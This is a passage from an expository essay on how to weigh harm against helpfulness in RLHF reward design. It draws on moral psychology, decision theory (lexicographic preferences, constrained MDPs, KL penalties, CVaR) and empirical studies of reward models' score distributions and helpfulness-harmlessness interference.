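Judging whether a response is harmful is closer to moral judgment than to gambling, and moral psychologists have compared how strongly people blame bad acts and praise good ones. In *Asymmetric morality*, Guglielmo and Malle (2019) addressed the problem that Corns raises about equal size. For some of their studies, they first had people rate acts, then paired bad acts with good ones that had equally strong ratings. For example, people rated burning down one's own house for the insurance money exactly as negative as paying a month's rent for a family facing eviction was positive. For the last study, they wrote sentences that differed only in the verb, such as "Tracy decided to steal from a children's charity" and "Tracy decided to donate to a children's charity".

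| Study | Participants | Average blame | Average praise | Top of scale | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 students | 3.71 | 2.89 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 92 adults at a transit centre | 4.21 | 3.99 | 7 | No |
| 3 | 55 adults at a transit centre | 2.32 | 1.81 | 5 | Yes |
| 4, several questions mixed together | 168 people online | 5.97 | 5.80 | 7 | No |
| 4, one question throughout | 254 people online | 5.84 | 5.10 | 7 | Yes |

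Blame was higher than praise in all five rows, but in two of them the difference could easily be due to chance. The combined effect was 0.34 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so it could be close to zero. Guglielmo and Malle call this partial support for "amplified" blame. The matching is imperfect because it assumes that people use the two halves of a rating scale in the same way.

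They found stronger evidence for what they call differentiated blame. Three of the studies varied how close a person was to acting. In study 2, average blame rose from 3.13 for someone who only thought about doing something bad to 3.60 for someone who wanted to do it and 4.40 for someone who planned it. Praise for the good acts rose much less, from 3.47 to 3.52 to 3.87. The combined effect was 0.67 standard deviations, about twice as large as for amplified blame, and it appeared in every study that tested it.

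In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) also found that people judge harming and helping differently. When 623 people read stories about harm, their blame depended much more on what the person had intended than on what happened (standardised weights of 0.70 and 0.26). For stories about helping, praise depended more on the outcome. When people imagined themselves as the victim of harm, their blame also depended more on the outcome.

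People therefore seem to use different information to judge harm than to judge help, which is a better argument for separate questions than a simple difference in strength. This argument may apply only in part to crowdworkers, who judge text and may not blame anybody for it. Someone judging how harmful a set of chemistry instructions is might still consider the user's apparent intent, which is much less relevant to how clear the instructions are.

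A third difference is how strict the rules are. In 2009, Ronnie Janoff-Bulman and colleagues distinguished prohibitions, such as the rule against stealing, from duties to help, such as giving to charity. People in their studies saw prohibitions as mandatory and helping as more a matter of choice. This finding is the closest to a harm limit, since a person can meet a prohibition completely by not doing something, while there is always more help to give. But people who call a rule mandatory may still accept some offers to break it.

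### The price of somebody else's pain

*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett et al., 2014) tested what people will accept in exchange for causing harm. The study used real choices because what people say about imaginary dilemmas is a poor guide to what they do. Each participant chose repeatedly between less money with fewer painful electric shocks and more money with more shocks. The money always went to the participant, but the shocks went to the participant in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others. Most people gave up more money to reduce the stranger's pain than to reduce their own.

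*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* reports that a model with separate measures of aversion to harming oneself and harming others fitted the choices best. Each measure works like a harm weight, μ. Suppose somebody wants at least 40 cents to take an extra shock and at least 60 cents to give one to a stranger. They would accept 50 cents to take the shock themselves, but not to give it to the stranger.

The result shows strong concern for other people, but it also shows that most participants would accept more shocks for a stranger if they were paid enough. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online version with imaginary shocks. Participants picked the option with fewer shocks in 46% of the trials that affected a stranger and 37% of those that affected themselves. In more than half of the trials that affected a stranger, they chose extra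 money over fewer shocks. People who refused to trade other people's pain for money would not have done that. However, the pain of a shock soon passes, and people might well refuse any payment to cause a permanent injury or a death.

There is also no single weight for a developer to copy. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (2017) replicated Crockett and colleagues' finding but added trials in which people could take shocks to benefit someone else, and most were very reluctant. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025), the extra concern for strangers disappeared when participants were avoiding a loss of money instead of earning some. Medication can also change the weights. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* reports that citalopram, an antidepressant, made people less willing to accept pain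 both for themselves and for others.

The weight people give to a harm therefore depends on who suffers it, who benefits and how the choice is presented. Requests to a chat assistant differ in the same ways. With the blocked drain, the user benefits but is also exposed to the toxic gas, while a plan to rob a bank benefits the user and hurts other people. A judge can take these differences into account, which a fixed harm weight can't do. But unlike Crockett and colleagues' participants, the judge neither causes the harm nor gains from it.

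### What one kinked scale can explain

A single scale that is steeper below zero than above it accounts well for loss aversion, including the activity that Tom and colleagues saw in the striatum. If loss aversion is absent for small sums, a single curve still works, but it must be gentler near zero and steeper for larger losses. Amplified blame, to the extent that it exists, also fits on one scale. So does the price people put on pain, as long as the weight on harm can vary with the victim and the situation.

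A curve can't represent ambivalence, because if subtraction gives responses A and B the same score, the curve gives them the same value too. Differentiated blame is a problem for a similar reason. People can rate one act as bad to the same degree that they rate another as good, yet pay closer attention to intentions when they judge the bad one. A curve can't represent that difference, because it lies in what people consider before they arrive at a value.

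A kinked scale can't represent an absolute prohibition either, since a large enough benefit outweighs any harm on it. The experiments don't show that people treat harming others as absolutely prohibited, at least for passing pain. People do describe prohibitions as stricter than duties to help, which fits a harm limit, but those who favour such a limit for an AI system need reasons beyond the claim that it copies human choices.

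## What a single number can and cannot express

Mathematicians can say fairly precisely when one number can represent a prohibition on harm, and the answer depends on what the number is used for. It might only have to rank individual responses. It might have to rank policies, which assign probabilities to many responses, so that a policy's harm is either an average or the probability of harm. Or it might only have to lead training to the right final policy, regardless of how it ranks the others.

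### Strict priority

Suppose a developer always prefers the less harmful of two responses and considers benefit only when both are exactly equally harmful. Economists call this a lexicographic preference, because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued score can represent such a preference when harm and benefit both vary continuously.

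Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*. Suppose some score $u(h, b)$ represents the preference, where $h$ is harm and $b$ is benefit. At any level of harm, a benefit of 2 is preferred to a benefit of 1, so $u(h, 2) > u(h, 1)$ and there is a gap on the number line between the two scores. At any higher level of harm, $h'$, a response with a benefit of 2 is still worse than a response at $h$ with a benefit of 1, so $u(h, 1) > u(h', 2)$ and the gaps for $h$ and $h'$ don't overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of harm has a fraction of its own. But the levels of harm are real numbers, which can't be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on as the fractions can. There are therefore more levels of harm than fractions, so the score can't exist.

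This argument holds only with continuous variation. Dean also shows that a score always exists when one can number the options, and one can number every possible text because each is a finite string of symbols. Sometimes that score can be a weighted sum. If harm comes in whole-number grades and benefit runs from 0 to 10, a harm weight of 11 gives harm strict priority, because one extra grade of harm lowers the score by more than the whole range of benefit can raise it.

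The difficulty returns when the number is used to rank policies. With a weight of 11, a policy that gives a grade 1 response once in a thousand times loses 0.011 on average, which a rise of 0.02 in average benefit more than offsets. With a weight of 11,000, the same happens for harms that occur once in a million times. No finite weight can express a refusal to accept any chance of harm, however small, in return for any benefit.

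### A score with two parts

Such a refusal breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which requires a break-even gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Also in 1954, Hausner showed that average utility still represents preferences that meet their other three axioms but not continuity. The utility of an outcome is then a list of numbers, compared in dictionary order, instead of a single number.

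Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list must be. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a condition under which two numbers are enough. Its Safety First axiom describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble among safe outcomes. For a developer who feels this way about toxic gas, no gamble between the thorough, safe drain instructions and the toxic mixture is exactly as good as the plunger. Any chance of gas makes the gamble worse than the plunger, but the safe instructions are better than the plunger if there is no chance of gas.

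If preferences among the safe outcomes meet all four axioms, the utility of an outcome $o$ is

$$u(o) = \begin{cases} (0,\, u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe} \\ (-1,\, 0) & \text{if } o \text{ is the unsafe outcome,} \end{cases}$$

where $u'$ is an ordinary utility function. Averaged over what a policy does, the first number is minus the probability of disaster. An assistant that causes a disaster once in a thousand times and otherwise has a utility of 100 averages (−0.001, 99.9). It loses to an assistant that is always safe and has a utility of 1, which averages (0, 1).

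Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to agents that act over many steps, assuming that past events don't change preferences about the future. Each step's reward is then weighted by the probability that the agent stays safe afterwards. They also compare strict priority with the alternatives in a route-planning example where the shortest path crosses a dangerous area. The agent goes around the area under strict priority or a limit of zero, but can cut through it under a penalty or a looser limit. If no route were completely safe, none would meet a limit of zero, but an agent following strict priority would still take the safest one.

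They accept that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon. Strict priority also fits language models badly, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. Two policies will hardly ever have exactly the same chance of disaster, so benefit would almost never break a tie. A developer who followed the rule literally would give up any amount of helpfulness for a tiny reduction in risk. The thresholded agents of Vamplew, Foale and colleagues avoid this by ignoring improvements in safety beyond a set level.

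### One number is not the same as a weighted sum

Vamplew and colleagues, in their reply to Silver and colleagues, cite the lexicographic result, but they also make a different point. Weighted sums can miss good compromises. In the blocked drain example, response A has a benefit of 8 and a harm of 5, while response B has a benefit of 3 and no harm. Add a response C that recommends a shop-bought drain cleaner, with a benefit of 4.5 and a harm of 2. Some developers would want C, which is more useful than B and much safer than A. But no harm weight μ selects it:

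| Harm weight μ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

A wins below a weight of 1 and B wins above it. At exactly 1 they tie, ahead of C.

This is a limitation of weighted sums, but a single score can still pick C. For example, a developer could score each response by its benefit and subtract 100 if it has a harm above 2.5. A then scores −92, B scores 3 and C scores 4.5. SFELLA, multiplication and Llama 2's switch also combine each response's scores into a scalar reward for training the policy. The developer needs separate scores to calculate that reward, but the training algorithm receives only the result.

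### Rules that apply to a policy's averages

The result is different when the rule applies to a policy's average benefit and harm instead of to each response. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider agents with several rewards and rules that rank policies by their average total of each. They prove that a single scalar Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can produce the same ranking only when the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Such a reward cannot reproduce strict priority, maximin or a limit on one of the totals, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

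Skalse and Abate require the scalar reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, including the bad ones. A less demanding standard would only require the reward to make one chosen policy optimal, and some Markov reward can do that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They defend the stricter standard by arguing that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. This concern is reasonable for language models too.

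They also show that a Markov reward can't express the usual forms of risk aversion about a long-run total, such as preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. This doesn't prevent a developer from building risk aversion into an assistant that gives a single response, because the developer can transform the score of the whole response.

### When the problem is memory

In other examples, the problem arises because the reward has no memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) takes one such example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). An agent alternates between two states and picks one of two actions in each. The states could be two rooms, each with a heater, and the designer could accept any policy that switches on exactly one heater.

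Suppose that switching on the heater adds $x$ to the total reward in the first room and $y$ in the second. The two acceptable policies earn $x$ and $y$, using neither heater earns 0, and using both earns $x + y$. If the acceptable policies tie for best, then $x = y$, and $x$ must be at least 0 and at least $2x$. So $x = 0$, and all four policies tie. Therefore no scalar Markov reward makes only the two acceptable policies optimal.

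Two rewards with limits can express the requirement to use exactly one heater. Miura in effect measures how much the agent uses the heaters (the second action) and requires between 2 and 8 units. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, using neither heater totals 0, using one totals about 4.7 or 5.3, and using both totals 10. More generally, Miura proves that enough rewards with lower limits can separate any acceptable set of deterministic policies from an unacceptable set, as long as no policy in one set behaves identically to a policy in the other.

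But a single reward computed from a history that includes the first heater would also solve the problem. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues accept that their negative results depend on the Markov restriction. Bowling and colleagues trace the heater example to a violation of their fifth axiom, which concerns adding rewards over time. Both the axiom and the example matter little for a chat assistant whose reward model reads the whole conversation, so the example is a weak argument for scoring harm separately there.

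### A limit on average harm

Memory doesn't help with a limit on average harm, as Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. If the policy answers the drain question with response A with probability $p$ and response B otherwise, its average benefit is $3 + 5p$ and its average harm is $5p$. With average harm limited to 2.5, $p$ can be at most 0.5.

| Policy | Average benefit | Average harm | Within the limit? |
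|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 8 | 5 | No |
| Always B | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| A and B equally often | 5.5 | 2.5 | Yes |

The best policy gives A and B equally often. If we replace the limit with a score of benefit minus μ times harm, A scores $8 - 5\mu$ and B scores 3. When μ is below 1, the best policy under this score always gives A, which breaks the limit. When μ is above 1, it always gives B, which lowers average benefit by 2.5 points. At μ = 1, every mixture scores 3, so the equal mixture is optimal, but so is always giving A. Therefore, no fixed μ makes the equal mixture the only optimal policy. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier is enough "the scalarization fallacy".

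The cause is a conflict with the independence axiom, which Bowling and colleagues demonstrate with a similar example. Under the limit, always giving B is better than always giving A, because A breaks the limit. Independence then requires that mixing each option equally with B preserve this order. But mixing A with B gives a benefit of 5.5 within the limit, while mixing B with B gives only 3, so the order reverses. Continuity also fails. The equal mixture of A and B is better than B, and B is better than A. But adding any more A to the equal mixture breaks the limit and makes it worse than B, so no amount of added A makes it exactly as good as B.

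Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, prove more broadly that no reward that stays the same over time can express the family of goals that are convex functions of how often an agent visits each state and takes each action. This family includes problems with limits on averages.

A weight that moves during training can still help, depending on how fast it moves relative to the policy. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the best policy was again an equal mixture. When the policy changed slowly and the weight quickly, the policy settled on the mixture. When the policy changed quickly and the weight slowly, as in most published methods that use two speeds, the policy kept swinging between the two extremes.

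### What the KL penalty changes

The tie at μ = 1 depends on the policy caring only about the score. In ordinary RLHF it also pays a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, and this penalty can break the tie. As the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows, that policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. With a reward of benefit minus μ times harm, the ratio of the two probabilities is

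$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{\left((8 - 5\mu) - 3\right)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{5(1 - \mu)/\beta}.$$

An equal mixture needs a ratio of 1. Taking logarithms and solving for μ gives

$$\mu = 1 + \frac{\beta}{5} \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

If the reference model gives A and B equal chances, the logarithm is 0 and the required weight is 1. Both responses then score 3, so moving away from the equal mixture adds no reward, and that mixture is now the only optimum. If the reference model gives A 90% of the time and β is 1, the weight must be 1 + ln(9)/5, or about 1.44, to bring the policy back to an equal mixture.

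The required weight also changes with the strength of the penalty and the limit:

| Chance of A under the reference model | Penalty strength β | Limit on average harm | Required harm weight μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.5 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1.72 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the reference model produces A so rarely that the policy stays within the limit with a harm weight of 0. The required weight also depends on the mix of prompts. If half of all prompts asked for harmless poems, the average could never exceed 2.5, and the required weight would again be 0.

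So a limit on average harm does correspond to a scalar reward in ordinary RLHF. But when the KL penalty is weak, a small error in the weight μ has a large effect. With β = 1, setting μ too high by 0.1 lowers the probability of A from 50% to about 38%. With β = 0.1, the same error lowers it to less than 1%. At Bai and colleagues' coefficient of 0.001, an error of 0.001 would also lower it to less than 1%, so in practice the policy would behave much as in Szepesvári's example.

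### Finding the weight before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that if some policy stays strictly within the limit on harm, some weight makes the best policy under the KL-penalised weighted sum the same as the best policy under the limit. That weight is unique as long as different responses to the same prompt differ in harm. An arbitrary weight generally won't produce the same policy.

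They find the right one by minimising what optimisation researchers call the dual function. For a harm score $C$ and a limit $b$, it is

$$D(\mu) = \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ e^{\left(r(x,y) - \mu\,(C(x,y) - b)\right)/\beta} \right]\right].$$

The inner average runs over responses from the reference model and the outer one over prompts. In the drain example, with a 90% chance of A and β = 1, the function is

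$$D(\mu) = \ln\left(0.9\, e^{8 - 2.5\mu} + 0.1\, e^{3 + 2.5\mu}\right).$$

The first term comes from A, which is 2.5 over the limit, and this term shrinks as μ rises. The second term comes from B, which is 2.5 under the limit, and it grows as μ rises. The function is lowest at μ ≈ 1.44, the same weight as before. A developer can calculate this weight from a sample of scored responses without training a policy.

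To test the method, Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and scored them with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models. They calculated weights for eight safety targets, then trained policies with those weights fixed. The measured gains in safety closely matched the predictions, and the policies came close to meeting their targets. The same cost model scored responses before and after training, so the results are stronger evidence that the calculation works than that people would find the responses safe.

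The result also helps explain why none of Dai and colleagues' seven fixed weights matched their moving multiplier. With a KL penalty, the best policy under their limit is also the best policy for some fixed weight. The moving multiplier must therefore have done better because the seven weights did not include the right value, or because training with a fixed weight ended further from its optimum.

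Unlike Dai and colleagues, Huang and colleagues also express the limit as a required reduction in average harm from the reference model. If the reference model gives A 90% of the time, its average harm is 4.5, so a limit of 2.5 requires a reduction of at least 2. This reduction doesn't depend on where zero is on the harm scale, because adding a constant to every harm score for a prompt raises both models' averages equally. Developers can therefore set the limit using comparisons alone, but a reduction of 2 doesn't guarantee that the remaining harm is acceptable.

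### Limits on the worst cases

An average can hide rare but serious harm. Suppose one response in a hundred has a harm of 5 and the rest have none. The average harm is 0.05 across all responses, 1 across the worst 5%, and 5 across the worst 1%. Finance researchers call an average over the worst cases Conditional Value-at-Risk.

Andrieu, De Lara and Seck (2009), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions*, connect limits on this average to loss aversion. They consider an investor who wants the highest average return but limits the average loss in the worst cases. If the limit covers the worst $1 - p$ share of cases, the investor acts like someone with a kinked value scale. Above an anchor point, each euro counts once. Below it, each euro counts λ times, where

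$$\lambda = 1 + \frac{\mu}{1 - p}$$

and μ is the Lagrange multiplier on the limit. In their example, the investor divides money between a safe asset worth €1,030 and a risky one worth €1,144 on average, with a standard deviation of €249. Limiting losses in the worst 5% of cases gives a λ of 6.6, and limiting them in the worst 1% gives 22. Tversky and Kahneman's median was 2.25, so in this example the limit implies a far stronger aversion to losses than people usually show.

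The match with loss aversion isn't exact. A loss-averse person measures losses from a reference point such as their current wealth, whereas the investor's reference point ends up where the worst 5% or 1% of outcomes begin. The investor also judges each plan by the least favourable of a family of kinked scales, one for each possible μ, rather than by one fixed scale.

A tail limit on harm can still lead to a scalar reward in RLHF. Once the anchor is set to its best value, the tail limit becomes a limit on how far harm exceeds the anchor on average. If some policy stays strictly within that limit, the result of Huang and colleagues applies. The reward is then the benefit minus a penalty on harm above the anchor, with no penalty for milder harms.

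### Who sets the weight, and when

The disagreement about what a scalar reward can express is real but fairly narrow. No scalar reward can represent a refusal to accept any chance of a harm. Without a KL penalty, a scalar reward also cannot single out the best policy under a limit on average harm if that policy has to mix responses. For agents that act over many steps, a Markov reward may also lack information about the past. In ordinary RLHF, however, a developer can limit average harm with a suitable scalar reward.

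The rest of the dispute is about who chooses that reward and when. With a single scale, judges set the balance between harm and benefit as they compare responses. With an explicit rule, the developer sets it before training. With a limit, the developer decides how much harm to allow, and the balance then depends on the reference model, the prompts and the strength of the KL penalty.

Fixing the weight and fixing the limit give different results when a developer changes the reference model. Suppose the old model produced A 90% of the time and the new one produces it 50% of the time, with β still at 1. If the developer keeps the old weight of 1.44, the new policy will produce A only 10% of the time, and average harm will be 0.5 instead of 2.5. If the developer keeps the limit and recalculates the weight, average harm stays at 2.5 and the weight falls to 1. A fixed weight therefore suits a developer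 who knows how much benefit would justify a given harm, while a limit suits one who knows how much average harm is acceptable.

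## What preference labels and trained reward models preserve

Harm weights and harm limits act on scores a network has learned from judges' labels. If the scores understate every harm by the same factor, a larger harm weight can correct them. But no rule can separate a mildly harmful response from a severely harmful one if the network gives both the same score. The usefulness of weights and limits therefore depends on how much of people's reaction to harm gets into the labels, and how much of that the trained network keeps.

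### The question put to judges

Developers usually ask judges which of two responses is better. In *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993), the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that people don't treat "which is better?" and "which is worse?" as opposite questions. He paired an "enriched" option, which had strong points for and against it, with an "impoverished" option that had neither.

In one problem, participants imagined being jurors deciding which parent should get custody of a child. Parent A had an average income, average health and a reasonable rapport with the child. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also had minor health problems and traveled a lot for work. Some participants said which parent should get custody, and others said which parent should not. The share awarding custody to B and the share denying it to B added up to 119%,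 when they would add up to 100% if denying custody to one parent were equivalent to awarding it to the other. Shafir's explanation, called compatibility, is that people weigh strengths more heavily when choosing and weaknesses more heavily when rejecting.

In the blocked drain example, the very useful but dangerous response A is the enriched option, and response B is the impoverished one. Suppose 60% of judges pick A when asked which response is better, and 60% of another group pick A when asked which is worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first set of labels puts A's score about 0.4 above B's, and the second puts it about 0.4 below. A single-score model trained on both sets would give A and B the same score.

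Later studies mostly failed to reproduce Shafir's results. A large international project ran the custody problem with thousands of people and found a small effect in the opposite direction. In 2021 Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated all eight of Shafir's problems. Two gave his result, two gave the opposite, and four showed no clear difference.

Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that people now judge the original descriptions differently. In new ratings, several attributes that had once seemed neutral, such as average working hours, seemed clearly good, so Parent A was no longer impoverished. They wrote two new versions with attributes that fitted the original design. In the first, 71% of participants awarded custody to the enriched parent and 57% denied that parent custody, a total of 128%. The total for the second version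 was 119%.

Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, offers a simpler explanation. Rejecting may be harder than choosing, so people do it less carefully and their answers move closer to an even split. Suppose 70% of people prefer B. In the choosing group, 70% pick B. In the rejecting group, less careful answers reduce the majority for B to 60%, so 40% reject it. The rates of choosing and rejecting B then add up to 110%, even though nobody gave extra weight to strengths or weaknesses.

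This explanation fits most of the published results, but it doesn't easily fit Shafir and Cheek's first new version. Carelessness can raise the rejection rate of a preferred option towards 50% but not past it, and 57% of their participants rejected the parent whom 71% of the others had chosen. The margin is modest and comes from one problem that the researchers designed to produce the effect, so compatibility remains possible but is far from established.

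Asking annotators which response is worse would give developers more information about harms if the compatibility explanation is right, but mainly noisier labels if Ganzach is right. Bai and colleagues, who had asked both kinds of question, later recommended that red-teamers pick the better response instead of the more harmful one. However, they also noticed that some crowdworkers got confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful reply. Either effect is probably smaller when annotators judge one named quality than when they judge which response is better overall. This may partly explain why Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed more often on helpfulness and safety separately than on one overall verdict.

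### Ten reward models and every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues studied how reward models' scores are spread out, whereas most studies test whether the models pick the right response from a pair. They used ten openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units in which language models read and write, and include words, parts of words, emoji and pieces of computer code. Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

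In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. The researchers used two published lists that rate how positive or negative English words are, and measured how steeply each model's scores rose with sentiment, separately for positive and negative words. The slope was steeper among positive words in eight of the ten models, and in nine when the prompt asked for the "best" thing. In most models, scores therefore differed more between good and very good words than between bad and very bad ones.

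The steeper slope for positive words looks like the opposite of human loss aversion, which would make the negative side steeper, but the prompt explains at least part of it. "Disappointment" and "murder" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so there is little reason for their scores to differ much. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher and the average slope became steeper among them. Only five of the ten models showed this reversal, so the prompt doesn't fully explain the steeper slope for positive words.

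The researchers suggest that developers may have caused the imbalance by always asking judges to pick the better response rather than the worse one, and they cite Shafir's work. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they didn't train any models on labels from judges who picked the worse response, and Shafir's effect is in doubt. The imbalance could also come from the language models that developers turn into reward models. Common words scored higher than rare ones, and under the "worst" prompt this held in eight of the ten models even after the researchers accounted for sentiment. Helpfulness and harmlessness don't explain a preference for common words, so it probably carried over from the earlier training on ordinary text.

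A reward model that distinguishes poorly between bad answers may not matter much when good answers are available. Christian and colleagues point out that RLHF pushes the policy towards high scores, so differences among high-scoring responses affect training most. But when every response the policy is likely to give is harmful, as with two working poison recipes, the reward model needs to tell bad answers apart. A harm limit also depends on this ability.

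### Why "best" was not the inverse of "worst"

Christian and colleagues compared the scores that tokens received as answers to a "best" prompt and a "worst" prompt. The plot was closer to a funnel than to the downward-sloping line we would expect if a reward model treated "best" as the inverse of "worst". Some tokens scored high on one prompt and low on the other, but a great many scored low on both. A few scored high on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own).

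The funnel makes sense if each score combines at least two judgments. One is whether the token is a sensible answer. A stray bracket, for example, isn't a sensible answer to any of the questions. The other is whether the token points in the direction the prompt asks for. The first judgment moves both scores together, and the second moves them apart. Psychologists make a similar distinction between how strongly people react to something and whether they are for or against it.

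Christian and colleagues conclude that the models may judge responses on several dimensions. That is a plausible account of the network's internals, but it doesn't show that the network keeps harm and benefit separate. The prompt is part of a reward model's input, so a single scale can consistently rank answers one way when the prompt asks for the "best" and another way when it asks for the "worst".

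The bottom of each ranking is more informative about harm. In one 2-billion-parameter model, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence. In a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, they were mostly fragments of code. In the larger model, the word "raping" scored −10.68 and the fragment "_headers" scored −10.75. Both are terrible answers to the prompt, but one is offensive and the other is merely useless. Someone who saw only the two scores couldn't tell which answer was offensive, and couldn't use the scores to set a limit on harm.

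Terms for groups of people also scored very low. "Homosexuals" was the second-lowest token in the same 3-billion-parameter model. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear often in the rejected responses of harmlessness data, and the models learned to penalise the words instead of the abuse. A separate cost model trained on similar data could make the same mistake, though a developer who inspected its scores would at least know that it was counting the word as a harm.

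### Agreement at the top and the bottom

Christian and colleagues also compared the models with people's rankings on EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and choose which they rank higher. The researchers used about 1.8 million votes from 12,515 users to rank roughly 7,500 items, and had the reward models score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

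Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings put every pair of items in the same order, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. By this measure, the models' average agreement with people across all items was 0.29, while their average agreement with one another was 0.55. Agreement with people was 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. If there are no ties, these figures mean that a model and the human ranking put about 60% of pairs in the same order at the top and 54% at the bottom, compared with 50% for guessing. People ranked the Holocaust last, and most of the models placed it considerably higher.

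The difference between top and bottom fits the finding about slopes, but neither figure is high, and the comparison is rough. The website's users are not a representative sample, they see pictures that the models don't, and some items had as few as six votes. Users also choose only which item ranks higher. If Shafir is right about compatibility, those choices produce a less informative ranking of terrible things, and some of the disagreement at the bottom would come from the human votes.

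### One network trained on both kinds of data

The ten models differ in their data, size and design, so they can't show what happens when a network has to learn about harm and benefit together. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested this directly by training single-score reward models on the helpfulness comparisons released by Bai and colleagues, on the harmlessness comparisons, or on both. They used six small language models from two families, with sizes from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in the newer family, and repeated each training run three times, producing 54 reward models.

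The two specialist models behaved like opposites on the standard benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy of each kind of model on four tests where guessing would score 50%.

| What the model should do | Helpful only | Harmless only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer an answer to a safe request that contains alarming words | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Prefer a refusal of a request that deserves one | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
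| Prefer the better of two ordinary answers | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Reject an answer that only looks helpful | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

The mixed model was the only one that beat chance on both of the first two tests, which is what a developer needs, but it did worse on each than the better specialist. On the last test it did as badly as the helpful model, although its training data contained half of what the test required. Averaged over all the harmlessness tests, the mixed models scored about 61% and the harmless specialists about 71%. On the helpfulness tests, the mixed models scored about 50% and the helpful specialists about 51%.

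Tanwar and Atanasova summarise the loss with a measure called retention, which is the mixed model's accuracy on the items that at least one specialist got right. Retention averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tests and 0.623 on harmlessness tests. It was above 0.9 for some ordinary comparisons of answers and about 0.25 for tests with answers that seem better than they are.

These averages make the loss look larger than it is. When two specialists disagree about a pair of responses, one of them must be right, so nearly every item counts as one the mixed model could have retained. Its retention could reach 1 only if it agreed with the correct specialist every time, and random guessing would give about 0.5. On the refusal test in the table, retention was 0.864, almost the same as the mixed model's ordinary accuracy. Comparing the mixed model directly with each specialist therefore gives better evidence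 of interference than retention does.

Even when the mixed model picked the right response, the gap between its two scores tended to be smaller. This result matters more for training a policy, because under a KL penalty the size of the gap determines how far training shifts the policy towards the better response. Suppose the penalty's strength β is 1 and the reference model gives a safe and an unsafe response equal chances. If the safe response scores 2 points higher, the unsafe one still has a probability of about 12% after training. If mixed training shrinks the gap to 1, that probability is about 27%, although the reward model ranks the pair correctly in both cases.

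### Where the two aims collide

To find the source of the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova looked at individual neurons, the small units whose outputs a network combines. For each reward model, they took the 10% of neurons most active on its kind of data and ablated them by setting their outputs to zero. In the harmless models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the helpful models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5, so in both kinds of model, the neurons that supported one aim interfered with the other.

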